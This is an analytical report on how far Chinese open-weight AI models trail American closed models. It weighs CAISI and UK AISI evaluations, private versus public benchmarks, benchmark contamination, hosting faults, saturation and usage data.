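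Anthropic's models also show this pattern. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 79% to 87%, while the PortBench score rose only from 60% to 61%. If a Chinese lab's models had done this, critics would probably have suspected the lab of training for SWE-bench Verified. The explanation may be innocent, since porting a whole program and fixing a bug in an existing one are different skills, but the same explanation could then apply to Z.ai's models.

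CAISI's two lags, eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, do not establish that Chinese models caught up by two months that spring. The two models scored almost the same on the benchmarks they shared:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 75.3% |
| PortBench | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| FrontierScience | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
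| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 39.3% |

Only the difference on CTF-Archive-Diamond is clearly larger than the usual error. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to an American model four months newer than the one it matched to V4 Pro.

CAISI changed the benchmark suite between the two reports. The July assessment used 15 benchmarks in four fields. It dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and added ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models write attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It is unclear how much of the two months this change explains, because CAISI did not publish a lag for V4 Pro on the new suite.

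### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the model's cyber capabilities and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only some cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

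On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The benchmark's most serious result is running arbitrary code on the target machine. K3 did this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models did it on an average of 20.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

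ExploitBench is public and Moonshot could have prepared for it, so K3's low score can't be explained by the test being secret. The low score also isn't evidence that K3's higher scores elsewhere are inflated, because a model with uneven skills would show the same pattern. An analyst who finds a Chinese model far behind on a private cyber test should therefore check its results on public cyber tests before concluding that its other scores are inflated.

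The Decoder suggests that distillation explains K3's uneven skill. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned plenty about programming from Claude's answers but little about exploits. This explanation fits the scores, but it assumes that the accusation is true. Moonshot might instead have put little effort into hacking skills, which would produce the same scores.

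The 44-point gap on ExploitBench is also a poor guide to the lag in months. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, only six to nine points above K3. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that assessment and 24% in the joint one. Still, most of the 44 points lie between the strongest American models and those of a few months before. UK AISI and CAISI placed K3 on a chart of cyber capability over time, but they warned that its position was less certain than other models' because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

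CAISI published its next report on a Chinese model, covering the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 17 September, according to the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited this finding in a joint report of 20 November, and concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

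CAISI's finding alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it ranks GLM-5.3 among open-weight models and not against American closed ones. The committees have stronger evidence from Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months earlier. But Barry measured a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index, so the old assumption may still hold for cyber skills in general, even if it doesn't for building exploits.

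### Objections to CAISI as an evaluator

Outsiders can't run PortBench, so they can't check whether its tasks are fair, how hard they are, or whether the hidden tests reject correct programs, a fault OpenAI found in many SWE-bench Verified problems. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description, but in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 it still described the benchmark in two sentences. The item response model treats each answer as right or wrong, whereas PortBench awards partial credit, and CAISI doesn't explain in either report how it reconciled them.

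Secrecy protects the PortBench tasks from Chinese developers better than from American ones. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the tasks leave its control only when it tests American models. Nobody has reported that an American company trained on them. If one had, its PortBench score would be too high, and CAISI would overestimate the Chinese lag on that benchmark.

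CAISI's main safeguard against configuration errors was to reproduce a developer's own scores before comparing models. It matched DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. For mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. These checks are good evidence that the models were running properly. But GPQA and AIME only require a model to answer questions, while some of the largest gaps appeared on PortBench and the hacking tests, where the model works through CAISI's agent software. Reproducing a published agent score would have been a better check on those tests.

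CAISI ran its cyber tests on the American models with their outer safety filters off, because the filters would block hacking tasks and hide what the models can do. That is sensible for measuring national capability, but customers can't buy these versions. The comparison also includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the general public. A lag based on these scores is longer than the lag between products on sale.

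As a US agency, CAISI also has a stake in the result. When it published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department, and a finding that Chinese models had caught up would have been unwelcome.

CAISI replies that it fixed its benchmark suite in advance. If so, it didn't drop benchmarks after seeing the scores, but readers have to take CAISI's word for this because the V4 Pro report gives neither a date for the commitment nor a public record of it. CAISI could still have initially chosen subjects in which American models are strong. The commitment also doesn't cover changes between reports, and the July assessment doesn't repeat it.

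Some of CAISI's published findings go against its supposed interest. In September 2025 it reported that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average, but seven months later it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also dropped abstract reasoning from its July suite, which probably made the Chinese lag look shorter. Politicians can use a short lag too, as the House committees did when they called for action against Chinese models.

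Political control over publication is harder to answer, because a fixed suite doesn't help if officials decide which reports appear. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later that month Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to the White House, asking it to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

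CAISI (2026) published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, nine days after completing it, and the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed, so any halt to reports on Chinese models was short. But CAISI's leadership was unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

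Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI no longer published results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Those results had been unflattering to Chinese developers, so the omission does not fit the idea that officials release only what makes China look bad. It also shows that the reports' contents can change without explanation.

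UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on its own narrow cyber tasks, which matches CAISI's finding. This check is not fully independent, because Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together, but British officials have less reason to exaggerate an American lead. There is no equivalent check on PortBench.

The last objection is that the headline figures mix public and private benchmarks. If CAISI's nine benchmarks for V4 Pro are weighted as it describes, the two held-out ones make up about 30% of the score. For GLM-5.2, PortBench was the only private capability benchmark, and it would make up about an eighth of the score if CAISI still weighted fields equally. Inflated public scores could therefore have shortened both estimated lags. Readers sometimes mistake the eight-month figure for a lag on private tests alone.

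CAISI's published scores aren't enough to calculate that lag properly. The oldest American frontier model in its PortBench tables is Opus 4.6, and both Chinese models scored well below it. On PortBench alone, V4 Pro was therefore more than two months behind and GLM-5.2 more than four. A more precise estimate would require PortBench scores for GPT-5 and the other American models of 2025.

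## Comparing lags on public benchmarks, private benchmarks and real use

CAISI's scores can't separate the lag on public tests from the lag on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML coding benchmark, found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones.

### The study of 17 benchmarks

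The team used threshold crossing, with thresholds five percentage points apart on most benchmarks, and got about 110 data points. On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The two groups have no benchmarks in common, so the team took the shared trend as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real.

The lag on public benchmarks agrees with the four months that Epoch AI measured for early 2026, or six months under its stricter rule. This is weak confirmation because almost all of the team's scores came from Epoch's database.

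The best open model can match closed models newer than a private lag of eight to ten months suggests. A strong new model can cross several thresholds at once, including low ones that no open model had reached before, and more than one of these crossings can count. The team counts the same pair of models only once per benchmark and drops crossings that another open model would probably have made sooner. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one ARC-AGI-2 data point, the team replied that K2.5 itself was less far behind, but it had closed a gap that had stayed open for about ten months.

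The same reader calculated that adding CAISI's score of 46% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro to the study would produce lags of about five months against Google and Anthropic models from November 2025, and eight to nine months against older models such as xAI's Grok 4. An analyst who matched V4 Pro only to the newest model it beat would report five months. The team also counts lags against older models, which makes the lags on both public and private benchmarks longer than a single match would. This doesn't explain the difference between the two, because the team counted both in the same way.

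No benchmark has tested every model, so the first open model recorded above a threshold may not be the first that could have crossed it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged each case and rejected a data point if an untested model would probably have changed the gap a lot. The only decisions the team overruled were some of these rejections. Opus belongs to the group of American closed models that this evidence is about. The team published its reasons with the data and code, so outsiders can check them.

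The scores themselves vary in quality.

| Benchmarks | Access | Who ran the models | Possible error in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | public | Epoch AI | none from the way Epoch ran them |
| GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro | public | mostly developers or outside contributors | either direction |
| Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench | public | organisers and outside contributors | either direction |
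| Humanity's Last Exam | public | organisers, plus self-reported or public scores for five open models | too short |
| WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons | private | one evaluator each | too long if hosting companies weakened open models |
| FictionLiveBench | private | one platform, with undocumented grading | either direction |
| FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4 | private | Epoch AI | too long, because OpenAI has most of the problems |
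| ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | ARC Prize Foundation | too long, because the tasks reach closed labs' servers |

Half of the private benchmarks are not fully private, and the known leaks favour closed models. To test a closed model on ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation has to send the tasks to the developer's servers. It can test an open Chinese model on another company's servers, so the Chinese developer never receives the tasks.

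WeirdML, METR and Epoch AI run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. However, bugs in a host's software can make a model slightly worse, and the evaluator may not notice. The team thinks this would lengthen the private lag in particular. Closed models may also benefit from luck, because most benchmarks test more of them.

Other errors make the lag look too short. All the open-model crossings on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, come from scores the team added by hand, and developers may have chosen flattering settings. The team also speculates that the lag is longer on real work than on private benchmarks, because closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. The known errors in the private benchmarks mostly lengthen the lag, so the difference of about four months between public and private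 benchmarks may be too large. An analyst could check this by recalculating the private lag from WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR alone.

The Chinese-only version of the study gives nearly the same results after July 2024, but it still leaves out China's closed models, which makes China look slightly further behind than it is. One of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was the first Chinese model to reach Gemini 3 Pro's level on Epoch's index.

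### Results on individual private benchmarks

WeirdML tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A model gets five attempts in each run, and only its best result counts. R1 passed o1-preview on Epoch's index after 4.3 months, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 comparison on 19 WeirdML tasks, found that no open model had caught up with the o1 generation after 11 months.

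Kimi K2 Thinking scored 42.1% on WeirdML in November 2025, matching Claude Opus 4.1, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a LessWrong review. Opus 4.1 was three months old, but OpenAI's o1, then almost 11 months old, had also scored about 43%, according to Ihle, who runs the benchmark. The threshold-crossing method counts from the first model to reach a level, so the lag was nearly 11 months. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 became the best open model on WeirdML but ranked behind versions of GPT-5.2, then six months old, thezvi reported. Ihle said that Z.ai's models were improving faster than expected.

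ARC-AGI-2 is the clearest case of a private score that changed quickly. In March 2026 the Chinese models tested on its semi-private puzzles all scored under 12%. Kimi K2.5, released that January, did worse than Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* list the scores since then:

| Chinese model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July 2026 | 61.4% |
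| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August 2026 | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October 2026 | 78.1% |

The Chinese score rose more than sixfold, but American models also improved. The best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified by December 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. Opus 4.6 scored about 69% in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 85% in April. The lag was therefore at least 5.3 months for Kimi K3 in July, and almost six months or more for DeepSeek's October model.

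The price fell much further, from $2.20 per task for Opus 4.5 to $0.04 for V4 Flash 0731, which scored 24 points higher, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). The higher score could reflect better abstract reasoning. It could also reflect training on similar puzzles, since ARC Prize publishes many practice tasks and the winning entries in its 2025 competition were open-source. Either would raise a semi-private score without any leak of the test tasks.

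The newer ARC-AGI-3 shows why a gap in points is a poor measure of the lag in months. DeepSeek's October model scored 5.81%, while the best American models scored 96 to 100%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored only 7.78% on 9 July, so the backward-looking lag was about 3.3 months. American scores jumped in the weeks after GPT-5.6, and no one knows how long a Chinese lab will need to make a similar jump.

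Epoch AI's FrontierMath has shown a long lag throughout 2026. Early in the year, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only Chinese open-weight model to solve any problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier. It solved one of 48, while GPT-5 Pro solved six, according to AIgazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*. Kimi K3 reached about 39% in July, when some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. OpenAI's access to the problems could have helped its models but wouldn't explain Anthropic's scores.

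The evidence from METR is older and more limited. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. A reader commenting on the 17-benchmark study put METR's figure for Kimi K2 Thinking at 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. The reader said that METR had used its old method and had not tested a newer Chinese model. METR uses outside hosts, so the model's true horizon may have been somewhat longer.

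Tests that labs are less likely to have prepared for can give more moderate lags. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. UK AISI had measured six to ten months for earlier open models, so the gap narrowed on these tests, whereas the WeirdML team had found it growing. Epoch AI put open models about seven months behind on a test using 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. The test requires vision, which GLM-5.2 lacks, so it measures a missing feature as well as reasoning.

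### Evidence for a smaller gap

GLM-5.2 did well on several tests of extended work in June 2026, according to thezvi. It came third on FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It came fifth in the rankings of Vals.ai, a company that tests models on professional tasks. It led PostTrainBench, where models improve other models by training them, slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. It also came second on Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

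thezvi concluded that GLM-5.2 did worse on tests that were harder to target, and that it seemed somewhat over-prepared for benchmarks, "but not excessively". The results don't fit this pattern neatly. PostTrainBench and Vending-Bench are less obvious targets than a famous coding benchmark, yet they were among its best results.

Kimi K3's initial results in July were even stronger. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills and none tested cyber skills, long documents or serious mathematics. The results supported the claim that K3 was close to the frontier in coding, but not that it was better overall.

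K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was 37 days old, so the lag was 1.2 months. scaling01 objected that short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58% of the index, and thought it measured everyday usefulness better than general capability. Nathan Lambert similarly bet in Interconnects that the index was "a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier". He expected open models to stay close in coding, where labs have plenty of public code and can check answers automatically.

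The table compares the two models' lags in months. Each lag is measured from the earliest known American model with at least the same score. "Or more" means that an older American model may have reached that score.

| Test | Type | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | mostly public | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | mixed | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| LiveBench | regularly renewed | 4.3 or more | |
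| ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | | 5.3 or more |
| WeirdML | private | 6.1 or more | |
| FrontierMath | private | | 7.1 or more |

K3 looks almost level with the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index but at least seven months behind on FrontierMath, where GPT-5.2 Pro still beat it. The index alone is therefore a poor guide to K3's mathematical ability. Besides whether a benchmark is private, the choice of composite index also affects the estimated lag. For each model, the lags on the two composite indexes differ by more than three months, about as much as the lags on public and private benchmarks differ in the 17-benchmark study.

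LiveBench scores are the best evidence against large inflation in the newest Chinese models. The benchmark's makers regularly replace the questions, which makes memorised answers less useful. In autumn 2026 DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked sixth with a score of 81.1, against 83.4 for an Anthropic model, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis reported by Mint. The analysts said the gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 15% earlier in the year to 9% in May and 3% after the DeepSeek release.

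Those percentages are differences in score and don't convert directly into months. A lab that has practised one type of question also has an advantage on new questions of that type. DeepSeek's model still trailed by much more on ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 72.9% in September and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.3%. Even so, if DeepSeek's model had depended mainly on leaked answers, it should have done far worse on LiveBench.

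### Work tasks and votes

Some evaluators try to test models on work closer to what customers pay for. GDPval-AA, from Artificial Analysis, compares models' work on professional tasks in pairs and converts the results into chess-style Elo ratings. GLM-5.2 scored 1524, according to WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026). About six weeks later, the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 1559, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Under the usual Elo formula, the DeepSeek model would win about 55% of comparisons with GLM-5.2.

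These ratings show that Chinese labs were improving at office work as well as at exams, but estimating a lag would require ratings of American models from the same version. Judges who compare finished documents may reward neat presentation along with correct content.

Surge AI runs several harder tests of office work. Its *DAYJOB* reports that Chinese models scored between 0 and 1.6% on one test, while the leader scored 10.8%. On another, Tencent's Hy4 Preview scored 15.6%, above Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 12.8%, and Kimi K3 tied with xAI's Grok 4.7 at 12.2%. With scores so close to zero, a few tasks can change the order. The results also call for caution because Surge sells training data to AI companies, and a lab that had bought similar tasks to train on would have an advantage.

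User votes have favoured Chinese models more. K3 scored 1,679 on Code Arena's web page ranking, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, according to The Decoder. By the same formula, voters would prefer K3's page to Fable's about 57% of the time. K3 also beat Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). GLM-5.2 ranked only 25th for text, though the entries above it included several versions of the same models.

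Arena voters can judge in seconds whether a web page looks good, but not whether its code is secure or easy to maintain. Their votes therefore measure style as well as skill, as the imitation models of 2023 showed. Labs can tune their models to the voters' taste in style, and American companies have done so too.

The users thezvi quoted gave mixed reports on GLM-5.2. Jeremy Howard judged it at least as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Another user found that it excelled at puzzle-like programming problems but struggled with real ones, and that it cost more than Opus 4.8 after counting the user's time. A third described how it took two hours to fix a server problem that Opus 4.8 had failed to fix. But GLM-5.2 had the advantage of first reading Opus's failed attempt in the project's history.

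### What usage and adoption measure

On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models, Chinese models accounted for about 19% of use in late 2025. By July 2026, models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

The change shows that many developers found these models good enough for the price, but not that they were as capable as the best American models. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in the figures, and price-conscious developers have the most reason to use a marketplace. Token counts also favor models that use more tokens for the same work. One developer quoted by thezvi complained that GLM-5.2 used far more output tokens than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of which were cheaper and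 smarter at their medium settings.

Downloads can be just as misleading. CAISI considered Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but a month later counted only 10% as many downloads of it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and under 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. R1 had attracted worldwide attention, while K2 Thinking is too large for most people to run on their own machines.

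In late 2025 the best Chinese models had near-frontier scores on some benchmarks and cost about a third as much per input token and a sixth as much per output token as American models. Yet most users outside China ignored them. This may be because their scores didn't carry over to new tasks. In tests by Artificial Analysis, seven Chinese models scored an average of 13.7 points lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 exam, while 12 Western models scored an average of 4.5 points lower. Human competitors did slightly better on the 2025 exam, so it wasn't obviously harder.

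Differential inflation would produce that pattern, but the evidence is weak. The p-value for the difference was 0.09, so chance could plausibly have produced it. In tests by another group, GAIR, Chinese models lost 19.4% of their score and Western models 15.6%. In tests by the company Vals, the losses were almost equal, at 11.2% and 10.8%. Many of the models also came out after the 2025 exam. If more of the Western ones had trained on its questions, their scores would have fallen less even if they were no better at new problems.

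Low use has many other explanations. Cheap tokens save nothing if the model needs six times as many, and running open weights privately requires expensive hardware and skilled staff. Chinese companies' own chat services were often slow because they had too few chips. DeepSeek's service had sent user data to China Mobile, a state-owned company. American suppliers offered to cover copyright claims against their customers, and many companies' purchasing rules discouraged Chinese suppliers. Lambert reported that Chinese open models had become a de facto standard among American startups, but that many larger companies couldn't use them even on their own servers.

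Any of these obstacles could keep use low even for a model as capable as its scores suggested. Use is therefore weak evidence for or against inflation, whether it was low, as in 2025, or high, as on OpenRouter in 2026. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues reported that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. They said that Kimi K3 had outscored Fable 5 on their own composite of benchmarks, but that they preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to the products Anthropic had built around the model, such as Claude Code, but largely to benchmarks being an imperfect substitute for real work.

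## Ruling out other causes of the gap between public and private results

Open models trailed closed ones by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones. Greater inflation of open models' public scores could produce that difference, but so could several problems with the tests themselves. Some of these problems lower Chinese models' scores on private tests, and others hide American models' lead on public tests. An analyst who doesn't check for them will overestimate inflation and correct the lag by too much.

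### Badly hosted open models

The outside companies that host open models for private tests may run them badly. A host may store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory, choose the wrong settings, or mishandle the format the model uses to call software tools. Each fault lowers the score and lengthens the lag estimated from private tests. Public scores are less affected because developers often produce them on their own servers.

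Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many odd benchmark scores for Kimi models came from wrong settings for the randomness of word choice. Moonshot also found a stark contrast on one benchmark between its own service and other hosts, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has a reason to criticise them, but it published a tool that lets anyone compare a host's tool calls with Moonshot's. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of debugging a Kimi model on a widely used program for running models, reports that thousands of tool calls on Moonshot's service produced no formatting errors.

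Nobody has converted these faults into months of lag. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured hosted open models in late 2025. Hosts offering the same model differed in how much text they accepted at once and in how they reported errors. Either difference could derail a long agent task, but the study didn't measure answer quality. The developers of the Swiss open model Apertus wanted to compare answer quality across five hosts, but they reported in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the question remained open, partly because several hosts don't expose the word probabilities that most of their benchmarks need.

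Outside engineers tested Apertus at lower precision. Storing its parameters in eight bits barely affected its performance, but one four-bit format made the smaller version output invalid numbers. An evaluator would notice a failure that severe but could more easily miss a mild loss. The programmer Simon Willison points out that even knowing a host's precision isn't enough to predict how well the model will perform.

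The safest check for poor hosting is to run the weights on one's own machines. An evaluator who can't do that can send the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then test statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Li and colleagues cite one such method, Model Equality Testing. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on servers it controlled, so poor hosting can't explain why the model trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified.

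### Test software and token budgets

An agent benchmark measures a model together with the software that shows it files and runs its commands. An evaluator who develops this software while testing American models may settle on prompts and tool formats that suit those models. This would lengthen the measured lag mainly on private tests, where everyone has to use the evaluator's software. On many public tests, developers can publish scores they got with their own software.

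*compar:IA* (2026) describes uneven treatment of open and closed models on the French government's site for comparing language models. At first, the site ran open models without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), while closed models usually came with default ones. A model called Chocolatine needed a custom prompt to perform comparably. The site's operators also couldn't verify that a closed model's answers came from the model alone, without extra tools or processing on the company's servers.

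Budgets can matter even more. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the company's Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 32 at its highest setting. Claude therefore led by 3 or 26 points, depending on its effort setting. The 26-point gap is the right one for comparing the best each country can do, but a customer with a fixed budget may see a gap closer to 3 points.

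To check for these effects, an analyst can run each model at two or more budgets and with a second set of test software, preferably one the Chinese developer recommends. If the lag changes by several months between set-ups, it is weak evidence about training.

### Developers' access to private tasks

OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and closed labs have had access to ARC-AGI tasks. If those companies trained on them, private results overstate the lag, but access doesn't prove that they did.

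A simple check for FrontierMath is to recalculate the lag without OpenAI's models. The estimate that Kimi K3 lags by at least seven months on FrontierMath needs this check more than most because it came from a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. ARC-AGI is harder to check because every closed lab's servers have received its tasks.

Chinese developers can gain access in the same way. When Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, so the private tasks must have gone to servers run by Moonshot or a partner, unless Moonshot had shared the weights early.

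### Saturated benchmarks and faulty tasks

Scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark, so a saturated public test can hide a real gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek-R1 and for a much smaller Qwen model distilled from it. The last two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
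|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| AIME | 79.8% | 55.5% | 24.3 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | 71.5% | 49.1% | 22.4 | 1.0 |

In percentage points, the student almost matched its teacher on MATH but fell far short on the other two tests. In log-odds, it trailed by about the same amount on all three. If MATH had been the familiar public test and AIME the new private one, the raw scores would have looked like strong evidence of inflation.

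Easy questions shrink a gap in the same way. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis drops the 30 that seven frontier models solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models had solved all 30 easy questions, the gap on the full set would have been 15 points.

Saturation distorts a lag measured in months less than a gap measured in points, because easy questions don't change the order of the models. But it does shorten the lag when a Chinese model is matched to the newest American model that isn't clearly better, because models that score near the maximum are rarely clearly better than one another.

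Faulty tasks lower the scores of the strongest models most, because those models would otherwise solve them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified implies that at least 82 of its 500 tasks, or 16%, have tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, no model could honestly score above about 84%. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both scored higher than that in CAISI's evaluations, so either the faulty tests accept some correct solutions or the models had memorized some of the fixes.

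Converting scores to log-odds corrects for the compression of scores near 100% but not for faulty tasks, which an analyst has to remove before rescoring every model. Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, by removing saturated questions and those in its public set, adding new questions and fixing faulty ones. Scores fell by an average of two points, but the median fall was only 0.6, so a few models probably lost much more than the rest. An analyst checking whether inflation differs between US and Chinese models would want to know which countries those models came from.

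### The mix of skills

The largest alternative explanation is that private benchmarks lean towards abstract reasoning and long agent tasks, and Chinese models may be weaker at these for reasons unrelated to test preparation.

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, released on 27 October 2026, shows how much the choice of tests matters. The best open model was 12 points behind the leader, compared with three on the previous version. The best models whose weights were already public, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3, were 26 points behind. In September, an earlier version of V4.1 Flash was about two points behind the American leader on LiveBench.

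Results on individual tests only partly support the idea that private questions exposed inflated scores. Artificial Analysis emphasised that private test sets or held-out answers now made up 60% of the index. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, said in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the new version removed gains that labs had made by optimising for public question banks. The table shows how much four of the nine tests contributed to K3.1 Pro's 12-point deficit to Claude Opus 5.5, using the weights and labels in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

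| Test | Subject | Tasks | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | research tasks for agents | public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | expert questions | public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | coding | private | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | physics | private | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

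These four tests account for almost all of the gap. The two with public tasks contributed about seven points and the two with private tasks about five, although both pairs have the same total weight. The other five tests roughly cancelled out, partly because K3.1 Pro led all models on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%.

A public test can still be unfamiliar to labs. Terminal-Bench-Science is at version 0.1, so they have had little time to prepare for it. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for results on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which had been public for much longer.

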